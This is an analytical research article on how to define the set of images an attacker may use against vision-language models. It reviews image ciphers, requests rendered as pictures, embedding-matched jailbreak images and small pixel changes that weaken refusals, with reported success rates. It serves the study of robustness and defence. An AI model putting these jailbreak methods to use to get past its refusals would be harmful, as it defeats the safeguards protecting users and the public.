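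All three judges agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Only 3.8% of the disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Another 35.4% were between misunderstanding and full compliance, so the judges disagreed more often about whether an answer addressed the hidden request.

Allowing five attempts also raises the success rates. With a single attempt, the image cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the text cipher on 4.4%. The five-attempt rates are more relevant for a user who can keep trying.

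### Plain text in a picture

A picture of a harmful request written out in plain text falls outside the ball. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared such pictures with the same prompts sent as ordinary text. The text succeeded on 35.6% of prompts with GPT-4o and 46.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while images at the most successful font size succeeded on only 7.7% and 21.6%. The gap was smaller for Mistral-Large-3 (85.0% against 75.5%) and nearly absent for Qwen3-VL (48.9% against 48.2%).

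Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), who work for the security vendor Enkrypt AI, report nearly the opposite in *Beyond Text*. They tested models with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects. Their text prompts almost never worked, but one way of rendering the prompts as pictures succeeded on up to 89% of the weapons questions with the Llama 4 models. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, the most successful pictures reached between 17% and 24%. GPT-4.1 was the only judge of whether an attack succeeded.

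The choice of prompts may explain much of this disagreement. Balakrishnan and colleagues used prompts from a collection of existing jailbreaks, many of which were designed to work as text. Of these, 229 came from GCG, an attack that searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply. On GPT-4o, the GCG prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as pictures. Kumar and colleagues started from text prompts that almost always failed, so pictures had little room to do worse. Together, the two studies suggest that pictures can get past a model that refuses the same request as text, but that putting a successful text jailbreak into a picture can weaken it.

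### Pictures with no reference image

Every distance calculated above is between an image and its original. The brightened photograph and the book cover with one word replaced both have originals, but the cipher doesn't, because it wasn't made by altering an existing image. When an attacker composes an image x′ from scratch, there is no reference image x, so the perturbation δ = x′ − x and its norm are undefined.

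Gilmer and colleagues gave a similar example of a person who disguises their face to impersonate someone else. They argued that a starting point would make sense only if the defender saw the face before the disguise went on. A composed picture is closest to what they call a "content-constrained input", where the attacker may send anything that carries a particular payload. For the cipher, that payload is the harmful request.

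A defender could choose a reference image anyway, but no choice is obviously good. Distance from a blank white page, for example, mostly measures how much ink is on the new page, so a harmful request and a recipe of the same length and font are about equally far from it.

The defender could instead measure the distance to the nearest image in a large collection of ordinary ones. If the collection contains only photographs, most pages of text, including harmless ones that users send every day, are far from every image in it. If it also contains screenshots, puzzles and diagrams with keys, some jailbreak images may closely resemble its members, and an attacker's page might already be in the collection, at a distance of zero.

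Research on classifiers found a way to do without a reference image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined the images that count as successful attacks on a classifier f as

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ contains the images that look legitimate to people, and o(x) is the label people would give to x. The definition does not use a distance. In the experiments, a generative model produced new handwritten digits that the classifier mislabelled, and five people labelled each one to check which digit it showed.

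One of the classifiers Song and colleagues attacked had a certificate guaranteeing that at most 5.8% of ordinary digits could be misclassified after changes of size 0.1 or less. All the new digits fooled this classifier by design, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The researchers pointed out that this did not break the defence, because the certificate only covered small changes to existing digits.

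Their definition replaces the reference image with a correct label, but a jailbreak has no correct label either. If F(x, t) is the model's answer to image x and prompt t, and J is a judge that returns 1 for forbidden output, the corresponding set for jailbreaks is

$$\{x : J(F(x, t)) = 1 \text{ for some prompt } t\}$$

This describes which images succeed, but it does not limit which images the attacker may try. If a user can upload anything, the perturbation set is every image the system accepts. Researchers can define bounded sets for particular edits, such as rotations up to a given angle, but those sets, like an l_p ball, require a starting image.

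### Misreading a picture or failing to refuse

A VLM can misread an image, as Qwen3-VL did when altered pixels made it describe a dog as a cat. It can also read an image correctly and then comply with a request it should refuse. These failures need different fixes, and a low attack success rate can hide the difference between them.

Azulay and colleagues' images only work if the model understands them. The picture riddles succeeded less often than the written ones because the models misunderstood them more often, not because the models were more careful. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 67.8% of the picture attempts and 37.1% of the written ones, but it refused only 25.8% of the picture attempts, compared with 37.9% of the written ones. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

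Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2% of attempts with the text cipher and misunderstood 0.6%. With the image cipher, it refused 45.8% and misunderstood 37.2%. Excluding misunderstandings, it complied at least partly with 4% of text attempts and 27% of image attempts. The overall success rate therefore understates how much less reliably the model refused once it had decoded the image.

Azulay and colleagues also examined the internal activations of two Qwen3-VL models. Earlier work had found a direction in a language model's activations that is associated with refusal. In the 32-billion-parameter model, activations pointed most strongly in this direction for harmful text, less strongly for openly harmful pictures, and much more weakly for scenes in which a harmless object had replaced the dangerous one. In the smaller model, words for the dangerous object still ranked highly in the middle layers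 after the replacement. This suggests that the model inferred the dangerous object from its surroundings without triggering a refusal, although Azulay and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) counted the two failures separately. They took pages of harmful text that was hard to read because it was tiny, blurred or rotated. They then optimised a pixel change of up to 32/255 to bring each page's embedding closer to that of its text, because their earlier work had linked closer embeddings to higher attack success.

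With tiny writing, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of 50 pages and refused 10. After the pixel change, it failed to read 10, refused 28 and complied with one. Most of the newly readable pages seem to have led to refusals. Mistral-Large-3 refuses less often, so better reading helped the attacker more. On blurred pages, its misreadings fell from 20 to 5, and the attack success rate rose from 52% to 72%.

On rotated pages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals also dropped from 27 to 19 and its empty replies from 13 to 8, while the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 22%. Balakrishnan and Mendapara take this as evidence that a small pixel change can weaken refusal as well as improve reading. The result is only suggestive, because they chose 50 prompts for which the altered page had failed on both GPT-4o and Claude. The starting rate was therefore zero by design, and some of the rise may be ordinary variation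 between attempts.

The altered pixels in these pages stayed within 32/255 of a reference image, but that image already showed a harmful request, so these pages also don't fit the idea of a ball around a clean image.

A VLM that was perfectly robust within every such ball would treat x + δ exactly as it treated x. If it complied with a harmful request on a page, it would also comply with every slightly altered copy. Robustness to small changes can prevent altered pixels from causing a misreading, but teaching the model which requests to refuse requires safety training that covers requests in pictures, including disguised ones.

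A defence can also check the model's reply instead of the image. Azulay and colleagues ran a text classifier with 0.6 billion parameters on replies to the image cipher. It flagged most of the replies that complied and few of the refusals. Such a filter needs no reference image or perturbation set, but they report testing it only on the cipher.

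## Can a larger pixel budget or another image distance close the gap?

For many of the edits that the l_∞ ball currently misses, raising ε enough to include them amounts to removing the bound. Turning even one pixel from black to white requires ε = 1, which allows every possible image. If the reference image is a uniform mid-grey, ε = 128/255 is enough to allow every image.

A large ball causes another problem for classifiers because it can include changes that alter what a picture shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) alters a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an l_∞ size of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else.

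If ε is at least 240/255, the ball contains all four pictures, and a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must mislabel the fourth. If ε is any smaller, the ball excludes all four, including the three that still show a rose hip. No value of ε separates the fourth picture from the other three, because the norm measures the size of a change but not its direction.

Switching to l_2 distance doesn't solve this. Any l_2 budget large enough to allow the brightened photograph described earlier also allows the replaced word, which changes the image less in l_2 distance.

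Whether the same argument applies to jailbreaks depends on where the harmful request is. If it is in the text prompt, the model should refuse regardless of the image. Enlarging the perturbation ball then never makes refusal the wrong answer, although a larger ball is harder to search and defend.

When the request is in the image, the right reply depends on the image. Suppose a user submits a page with a recipe and asks for help with it. A large enough ball around that page also contains a page with a request for help with a weapon. A model that treats every image in the ball alike must, as in the rose hip problem, either refuse to help with the recipe or comply with the weapon request.

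Researchers have proposed several better ways to define the set of images an attacker may use. They developed these methods for classifiers, so the results are a source of ideas but not evidence of how well current VLMs refuse.

### Taking direction into account

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called projected displacement. It scores a change δ by how far it moves the image x towards images with a different label. If x̃ is a training image from another class, the score is

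$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta,\, \tilde{x} - x \rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2}$$

The inner product ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ is positive when δ points towards x̃ and zero when the two directions are at right angles. A change straight towards x̃ scores 1 when it covers half the distance, so if x̃ is 100 away in l_2 distance, a change of size 50 scores 1. Random noise of size 80 that moves the image only 2 units in that direction scores 0.04 for the same x̃, despite being larger.

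They compared each image with 50 representative images from every other class. On ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, that gives 49,950 directions per image. The halfway point is a rule of thumb, because nobody knows exactly where on the way to x̃ the correct label changes. For an idealised version that uses the true point of change, they prove that any perturbation that changes the correct label scores more than 1. The perturbations below any given score form a convex set with flat sides, so PGD's projection step still works.

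To test projected displacement, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 combinations of corruption and severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the corruptions with swapping a photograph for one from another class. Many of the corruptions were as large as the swaps in l_∞. With projected displacement, some thresholds excluded the swaps but kept most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a distance based on neural networks and human judgements of similarity, also separated the two.

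Replacing a whole photograph is an easy case, though. A change's score is at most twice its l_2 size divided by the distance to the nearest x̃. If that distance is 100, a new word with an l_2 size of 30 scores at most 0.6 and passes as harmless, even if it reverses the meaning of the page.

An example from Muthukumar and colleagues shows a related weakness. A change to the background scored 1.4, while a change to the main object scored only 0.68. When they counted only the object's pixels, the background change scored 0 and the object change scored 1.78. The correction is sensible, but it requires knowing which pixels matter.

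They also tested six robust classifiers with ε = 16/255. When the altered images also had to satisfy a limit on projected displacement, accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for another. Some rise was likely, because the extra limit leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from. They designed the attack for the l_∞ ball and then projected its images into the smaller set, so an attack designed for the smaller set would probably lower accuracy further. The test doesn't show how the classifiers handle large, harmless corruptions, since every image stayed within 16/255.

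Projected displacement is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it needs images with class labels. A defender could use known jailbreak images for x̃ instead. But changes that lead towards a known jailbreak would then score high, and the perturbation set includes only low-scoring changes, so it would leave out the attacks the defender most needs to cover.

### Bounding the edit

Another option is to limit the settings of an edit, such as the angle of a rotation. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write an edit as a function g of the image and k settings. With a budget ρ, the perturbation set is

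$$\{\, g(x, \epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_k) \;:\; \|(\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_k)\|_p \le \rho \,\}$$

Rotation, hue, saturation and lightness each need one setting. Brightness and contrast together need two:

$$g(x, \epsilon_b, \epsilon_c) = \min\big(\max((1 + \epsilon_c)\,x + \epsilon_b,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

Brightening a photograph by 0.1 means setting ε_b to 0.1 and ε_c to 0, no matter how many pixels change. The ordinary l_p ball is the special case in which every pixel value has its own setting.

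Robustness to an image edit is much easier to certify when the edit has few settings, such as a rotation angle. But testing a list of angles isn't enough, because an attacker can choose one between any two that the defender tested. Mohapatra and colleagues instead built the edit into extra layers in front of the classifier, so that existing tools for l_p certificates could work on the edit's settings.

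On a small network for CIFAR-10, they certified hue shifts of up to 108° around the colour wheel on average. A search first found errors at 118° on average, so the certified shift could not have been much larger. When they instead gave the same kind of tool a range for each pixel value, the certified shift fell to about 3°. Those ranges also include independent pixel changes that no single hue shift can produce.

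Rotation was harder to certify because the tool's approximations also cover averages of a picture and its rotated copy, which are double exposures rather than rotations. Mohapatra and colleagues had to divide the angles into intervals of half a degree, and each interval into 100 parts. They then certified about 46° for one handwritten-digit network, close to the 51° at which the search found errors. For the CIFAR-10 network, they certified only 11°, while the search found errors at 31°. All these networks were tiny by current standards, and the tests considered one randomly chosen wrong class at a time.

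This approach carries over to VLMs better than projected displacement does, because a defender can state a requirement without class labels. For example, a model that refuses the request on a page should also refuse it when the page is tilted by up to 20°. The defender still needs a starting page, and the requirement covers only the listed edits. Rotating a page by 90° made jailbreaks less successful in Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, so a user has little reason to try it. More successful attacks, such as picture ciphers and replaced objects, have no obvious parameter, like an angle, that a defender could limit.

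### Comparing what a network computes

A defender could keep adding edits to the list, but robustness to one kind of edit often doesn't extend to another. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tried to cover many kinds at once by limiting how different the edited image looks from the original. Human judgements are too slow to use inside an attack or a training run, so the paper used an existing substitute called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

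LPIPS runs both images through an image classifier and compares the activations. At each position in each layer, the classifier computes a vector, which LPIPS scales to length 1. If a_l(x) collects the scaled vectors from layer l, which has n_l positions, then

$$\psi(x) = \left(\frac{a_1(x)}{\sqrt{n_1}}, \dots, \frac{a_L(x)}{\sqrt{n_L}}\right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\psi(x) - \psi(x')\|_2$$

Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting perturbation set, all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the neural perceptual threat model.

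One study compared LPIPS distance with about 14,000 human judgements. Each participant saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a short blank screen between them, and said whether the images were the same. Across seven attacks at three budgets each, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. This supports using LPIPS to measure how noticeable an attack is on average, but the correlation for individual images could be much weaker.

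Perceptual adversarial training then looks for classifier weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst image in each set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x', x) \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, with an l_p limit on the inner search. The LPIPS set has no simple shape, so exact projection onto it is difficult. During training, Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster search that penalizes images for exceeding the limit. Some images still exceed it, which is acceptable in training but would make an evaluation unreliable.

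The table gives the percentage of images from 100 ImageNet classes that were classified correctly. The spatial attack shifts parts of the image slightly, and the recolouring attack changes its colours. "All five" is the percentage of images classified correctly under every one of the l_∞, l_2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks. The last column gives accuracy under Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within an LPIPS limit.

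| Training | No attack | l_∞ | l_2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against l_∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against l_2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Against spatial | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Against recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
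| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Training against recolouring barely improved accuracy against the other attacks. Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet its accuracy against all of them together was more than twice that of the next best method. This is probably because LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that people notice about equally, while pixel distances for the same changes vary widely, so one moderate LPIPS limit covers many kinds of change.

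The gain came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 89.1% to 72.6%. Even within the kind of set it was trained on, the classifier was only 2.4% accurate against the strongest LPIPS attack. The five attacks were new to the classifier, but their images lie mostly within the perceptual set. Laidlaw and colleagues note that visible patches fall outside it.

For a VLM, an LPIPS limit would suit a threat model in which a seller wants a doctored product photo to look untouched. It allows slight warping and recolouring that a small l_∞ ball excludes, and a defender could require the model's description to stay the same for all images within the limit. It is of little use against a user who uploads their own picture and doesn't need it to look unaltered.

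Images that look similar can also differ in meaning. Squared LPIPS distance averages over the positions in each layer, so an edit to a small area, such as one new word on a page, may add little to the distance and could stay within the limit. An attacker may also be able to fool the network that computes the distance.

### Relying on human judgement

The last fix drops the image distance altogether and requires only that people still see the same thing. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) changed colours and textures with no limit on pixel norm. Its colour attack, cAdv, used a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The attack mostly left areas unchanged where the network predicted one colour with high confidence, such as a grey road, and changed objects that could plausibly be many colours, such as an umbrella. The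 texture attack borrowed patterns from another image.

Both attacks made standard classifiers choose a particular wrong label more than 97% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an altered image next to its original for three seconds and asked which was real. People chose the altered one 47.6% of the time for the best version of the colour attack and 43.3% for the best version of the texture attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

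They also attacked a captioning model, the closest any of these experiments comes to a VLM. In one case the caption mentioned a sitting cat instead of a stop sign. These were selected examples without a success rate, and none was a jailbreak.

Later work cast doubt on how natural such images look. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, start with a precise definition. Suppose image x has one correct label, classifier f gets it right, and the attacker produces x′ by some method that isn't defined by an l_p limit on the pixels. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

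1. people most often give x′ the same label as x;
2. f gives x′ a different label;
3. people's average rating of how real the altered images look is within Δ of their rating for the originals.

The third condition compares averages, so it tests an attack as a whole rather than each image. The definition leaves out images made from scratch, such as Song and colleagues' generated digits, because they have no original.

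Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested three colour attacks and three attacks that use diffusion models against a classifier adversarially trained to resist small l_∞ changes. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real images and 50 images from one attack.

| Attack | Method | Success against classifier (%) | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images |
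|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

No attack came close to the 0.2 limit. AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.11, but rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often, and its images looked the least real.

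The result for cAdv is very different from the one Bhattad and colleagues reported. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier may force the attack to make larger changes, and that authors may choose flattering examples. The task also differed, since the later participants rated single images without a three-second limit. So the early result doesn't establish that large colour changes generally go unnoticed, although a better attack might still hide them.

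Whether an image belongs to this set also can't be computed. The automatic quality measures that Fazlija and colleagues tried gave Natural Color Fool the best overall score, and even the measure closest to human ratings rarely had a correlation with them above 0.3 for individual images. GPT-4o flagged most of the altered images from five of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. A study with human raters costs about £215 per attack, which is affordable for evaluating a finished attack, but training against this set would require a judgement at every step of the search.

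Even if human judgements were free and instant, the definition wouldn't fit a jailbreak, because its first two conditions compare labels. If a judge of the model's output replaced those conditions, the third would still matter for a doctored product photo, but not for a user's own page of text. For that user, the definition would set no limit on the image, as in the jailbreak version of Song and colleagues' definition.

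## What does a bound in CLIP embedding space allow and exclude?

A defender can also measure image distance by comparing embeddings from the kind of vision encoder the VLM uses. This resembles LPIPS, which compares activations from an image classifier.

### Bounding images or bounding vectors

An embedding bound can mean two different things. The image-side embedding bound is a set of real images:

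$$\{x' : d(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)) \le r\}$$

Here φ is the encoder, x is the reference image, d is a distance between embeddings and r is the budget. The feature-side embedding bound is a set of vectors:

$$\{\varphi(x) + u : \|u\| \le r\}$$

An attacker who can only upload images can't submit a vector, so only the image-side set describes what they can do. But the feature-side set is easier to work with, because the search can skip the encoder and PGD can project onto the set, an ordinary ball, by shrinking u. The image-side set has no simple shape in pixel space, so finding the nearest image in it is hard, even though checking whether a given image belongs takes only one pass through the encoder.

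If d is straight-line distance, the embedding of every image in the image-side set lies in the feature-side set. A model that refuses a request for every vector in the feature-side set therefore also refuses it for every image in the image-side set. The reverse doesn't follow, because the feature-side set may contain vectors that no image produces. The model could fail at one of those vectors, but no image would trigger that failure.

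Such vectors are easy to find. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, but adding u usually changes the length. With r = 0.447, the result can have any length from 0.553 to 1.447. Rescaling it would correct the length, but it might still point in a direction that no image's embedding has. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) kept nearly all the information in one CLIP model's image embeddings using only 319 of 1,024 directions. A random u has on average about 69% of its squared length in the other 705 directions, where real images barely differ.

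*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) defined a box of embeddings around each class average to verify CLIP as a classifier. It used an image generator to check what the vectors in the box looked like as pictures. A violation inside the box could mean either that CLIP had a fault or that the box was too permissive.

Both definitions also leave open whether to use CLIP's single vector for the whole image or the grid of patch vectors that a VLM such as LLaVA reads. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) treats the single vector as holding the most direct content of the image and the patch vectors as holding specific visual features. A bound on the single vector allows many changes that preserve the content, but it doesn't limit what the language model receives. A bound on the whole grid does, but it may exclude a copy of the photograph shifted sideways,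 because the objects then fall in different patches.

### Existing uses of embedding bounds

Both definitions formalise the idea of a bound in embedding space so that it can be compared with an l_p ball. Neither is an established threat model for VLMs, and related papers use embedding distance in other ways.

Papers on CLIP-based models still tend to limit how much the attacker can change the pixels. *Robust CLIP* (2024) uses an l_∞ limit, and both *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) state general l_p limits. For jailbreaks, *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the attacker by tactics, such as writing the request in the picture, rather than by a distance limit.

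*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to defining an explicit set in embedding space. It represents a semantic change as a movement of the image's embedding within a subspace, and certifies the model's prediction over such movements. This definition is feature-side because it moves vectors rather than images. The paper covers CLIP-style classification, where the model picks the class label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's, so it has no direct counterpart to a refusal.

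*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between an encoder's features for a clean image and for an attacked copy. This guarantee limits how the defended encoder responds to an attack, but it doesn't define which images the attacker may submit. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) also includes a feature-side approach, in experiments that perturb internal image representations during training.

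None of these papers studies a VLM attacker who can use any real image within CLIP distance r of a clean one, so they offer no standard value of r comparable to 8/255 in l_∞ research.

### How far is a given r?

The table uses the formula given earlier to convert the cosine between two CLIP embeddings into a distance.

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.141 |
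| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.447 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.414 |

A cosine of 0.9 sounds close to 1, but the distance is almost a third of the distance between two vectors at right angles.

Unrelated pictures also tend to have a cosine above 0 in CLIP's embedding space. Levi and Gilboa (2024) found in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* that the image embeddings lie on a shell that isn't centred at the origin. The average cosine over all pairs in a set of unit vectors equals the squared length of their mean. If that mean had a length of 0.7, for example, the average cosine would be 0.49, and a radius of 1.01 would reach an image of average similarity.

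Levi and Gilboa also measured each image's "conformity", meaning its average similarity to the rest of a dataset. Conformity varies between images, so the same r probably allows many more images around a common kind of photograph than around an unusual one.

Some evidence suggests that a cosine threshold can group images by content. *SpaceVLM* (2025) compared photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and found that images from the same class cluster together with high similarity. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, a single threshold can separate one concept from the rest. A defender could then choose r to keep most pictures of the same thing inside the set. But this evidence concerns everyday objects, so it is weak evidence about two pages of text that differ only in the request they contain.

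### Pixel distance against embedding distance

An image can be near the reference image in pixel distance but far from it in CLIP embedding space, or the reverse. The next table uses a photograph of a beach as the reference image.

| | Near in embedding | Far in embedding |
|---|---|---|
| **Near in pixels** | The same photograph with one pixel value changed by 1/255 | The same photograph with optimised noise of at most 2/255 that makes a VLM describe something else |
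| **Far in pixels** | Another photograph that would suit the same captions | A page with a written request |

A small l_p ball covers the top row, and a small image-side embedding bound covers the left column. The written page is outside both.

The top-right cell is the hardest case for embedding bounds. *VEAttack* (2025) attacked only the vision encoder, with changes of at most 2/255, and performance fell by 94.5% on image captioning and 75.7% on questions about images. The language model had not changed, so the damage must have come through the vectors it received. Zhang and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL also worked this way.

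A small embedding ball around the clean photograph excludes this noise, because the noise moves the embedding far away. The ball therefore leaves out the attacks that motivated most robustness research, even though the bound was meant to cover more than the l_p ball does. A developer could show that a model behaves well for every image in the embedding ball and still not know how it behaves under noise that no person would notice.

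Some images are hard to place in the table because they are far from the original under one pixel norm and close under another. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) edits a few hundred of a blank image's 150,528 values so that the embedding matches a chosen target better than other candidates. Changing 300 values by the full range gives an l_∞ size of 1 but an l_2 size of only 17.3, not far above the 12.2 that the 8/255 ball allows. If we count changed values instead, the edited image is very close to the blank one.

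### Enlarging the radius or joining the sets

A larger r can include the noisy image, but it also includes other images. Suppose noise moves the embedding of a dog photo to that of a cat photo. Any r that includes the noisy dog photo then also includes the cat photo, along with every other image whose embedding is at least as close to the original dog photo's. A model that had to describe every image in the set the same way would have to call the cat a dog.

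As with a large pixel ball, that conflict doesn't arise if the harmful request is in the text prompt. At r = 2, the set contains every image.

Another option is to allow anything in either set:

$$\{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ or } \ d(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)) \le r\}$$

This union covers three of the table's four cells without requiring a large r. It is also simple to test, because an evaluator can search the two sets separately and take the attacker's better result.

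However, the union misses an attacker who combines the two kinds of change. They could replace the beach photograph with another one that suits the same captions, then add noise of 2/255 to the new photograph. The replacement takes the image far away in pixels, and the noise takes it far away in embedding. To include this attacker, the set would have to allow a small pixel change to any image in the embedding ball:

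$$\{x'' : \|x'' - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)) \le r\}$$

This larger set seems closer to what a defender would want, though searching it means choosing a picture and its noise together.

A more robust encoder would reduce the problem. If the embedding of every image within ε of x in pixel space had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the embedding of x, the whole pixel ball would map into the embedding ball of radius 0.447. A guarantee like the one in *Feature-Space Smoothing* could establish this, but a standard CLIP encoder has no such guarantee.

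### Attacks that work through the encoder

The main argument for embedding bounds is that the language model receives an image only through its encoder. Two images with identical patch vectors lead to identical probabilities for every answer, no matter how different their pixels are, so an attacker who wants a different answer has to change those vectors.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, showed that an attacker can build a jailbreak with access to the encoder but not the language model. They split a harmful request into a vague text prompt and an image that supplied the forbidden subject. They optimised the image until its embedding was very close to that of a target, although the image didn't look like the forbidden subject.

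The experiments covered four kinds of target in eight categories of forbidden content, with 64 images and 6,400 queries in total. Three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. When the target came from a picture of objects, words or both, the average success rate was 85% to 87% on LLaVA and 60% to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, another VLM from 2023. When the target was the embedding of a text, the rate was below 1% on both models.

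The high success rates are good evidence that the embedding can carry an attack, since the pixels contained no recognisable trace of the forbidden subject. They don't measure how well the attack would work on current models. They also don't measure what a small pixel change can do, because the only limit on the image was that it not look like the harmful one.

Whether a small embedding ball includes these attack images depends on the reference image. If an attacker starts from a harmless photograph, a small ball around that photograph excludes the finished attack image, but one around the harmful target picture includes it. A defender could therefore use known harmful pictures as reference images and require the model to refuse the accompanying request for every image within embedding distance r of them. This would cover some jailbreaks that look nothing like the harmful pictures, but the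 same balls might also contain harmless images, such as a museum photograph of an old weapon.

The failure with text targets shows that CLIP distance to a text and CLIP distance to an image are not interchangeable. Levi and Gilboa found that image and text embeddings lie on separate shells that a flat boundary can divide. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image optimised to match a text embedding ends up far from real images in the embedding space, so the language model interprets it poorly.

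### Large pixel changes with small feature changes

An embedding bound would be especially useful if many attacks that change an image's pixels a lot change an encoder's features only a little. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) reported this pattern for image classifiers in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*.

Their encoder f was the first part of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, and they trained a decoder $f^{-1}$ to turn its features back into images. If M is the target classifier and $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of permitted changes to the features, the attacker solves

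$$\max_{a \in \mathbb{A}} L\big(M(f^{-1}(a(f(x)))),\, y\big)$$

Their own definition starts with features but ends with an image, which the attacker can submit. They also required that re-encoding the decoder's image give nearly the intended features on average. This condition addresses the problem of vectors that no image produces.

VGG-19's features come in channels, each a grid of numbers. The attack rescaled each channel's mean and spread, which earlier work on image style had linked to properties such as colour and texture. When the attack sought any wrong label, it could change each mean and each spread by a factor of at most 1.5. A CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 77.8% without an attack, 41.4% under PGD and 7.1% under the feature attack.

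The next table gives the l_2 size of the changes for several robust classifiers. "Redrawn" images went through the encoder and decoder without an attack.

| Dataset and test | Pixels: PGD | Pixels: redrawn | Pixels: feature attack | Features: PGD | Features: redrawn | Features: feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.01 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 1.51 | 1.85 | 4.08 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 43.4 |
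| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.47 | 1.85 | 4.72 | 37.9 | 25.2 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 19.5 | 45.0 | 69.1 | 375 | 193 | 283 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.2 | 44.7 | 54.9 | 227 | 214 | 236 |

The feature attack's changes were about two to six times as large as PGD's when measured in pixels, but between 25% smaller and 23% larger when measured in features. This appears to support an embedding bound, because a single feature budget would cover both attacks.

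But the way Xu and colleagues measured feature distance makes their attack look small. Before comparing two images, they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its spread, and these are exactly the quantities the attack changes. Suppose a channel has values B, mean μ and spread σ. The attack multiplies the spread by s and the mean by m, so B becomes s(B − μ) + mμ. The measurement then gives

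$$\frac{s(B-\mu) + m\mu - m\mu}{s\sigma} = \frac{B-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is the value for the original image. The attack's intended change therefore counts as zero, and the distances in the table come from imperfect redrawing. In the last row, redrawing without any attack already accounts for most of both the pixel and the feature distance.

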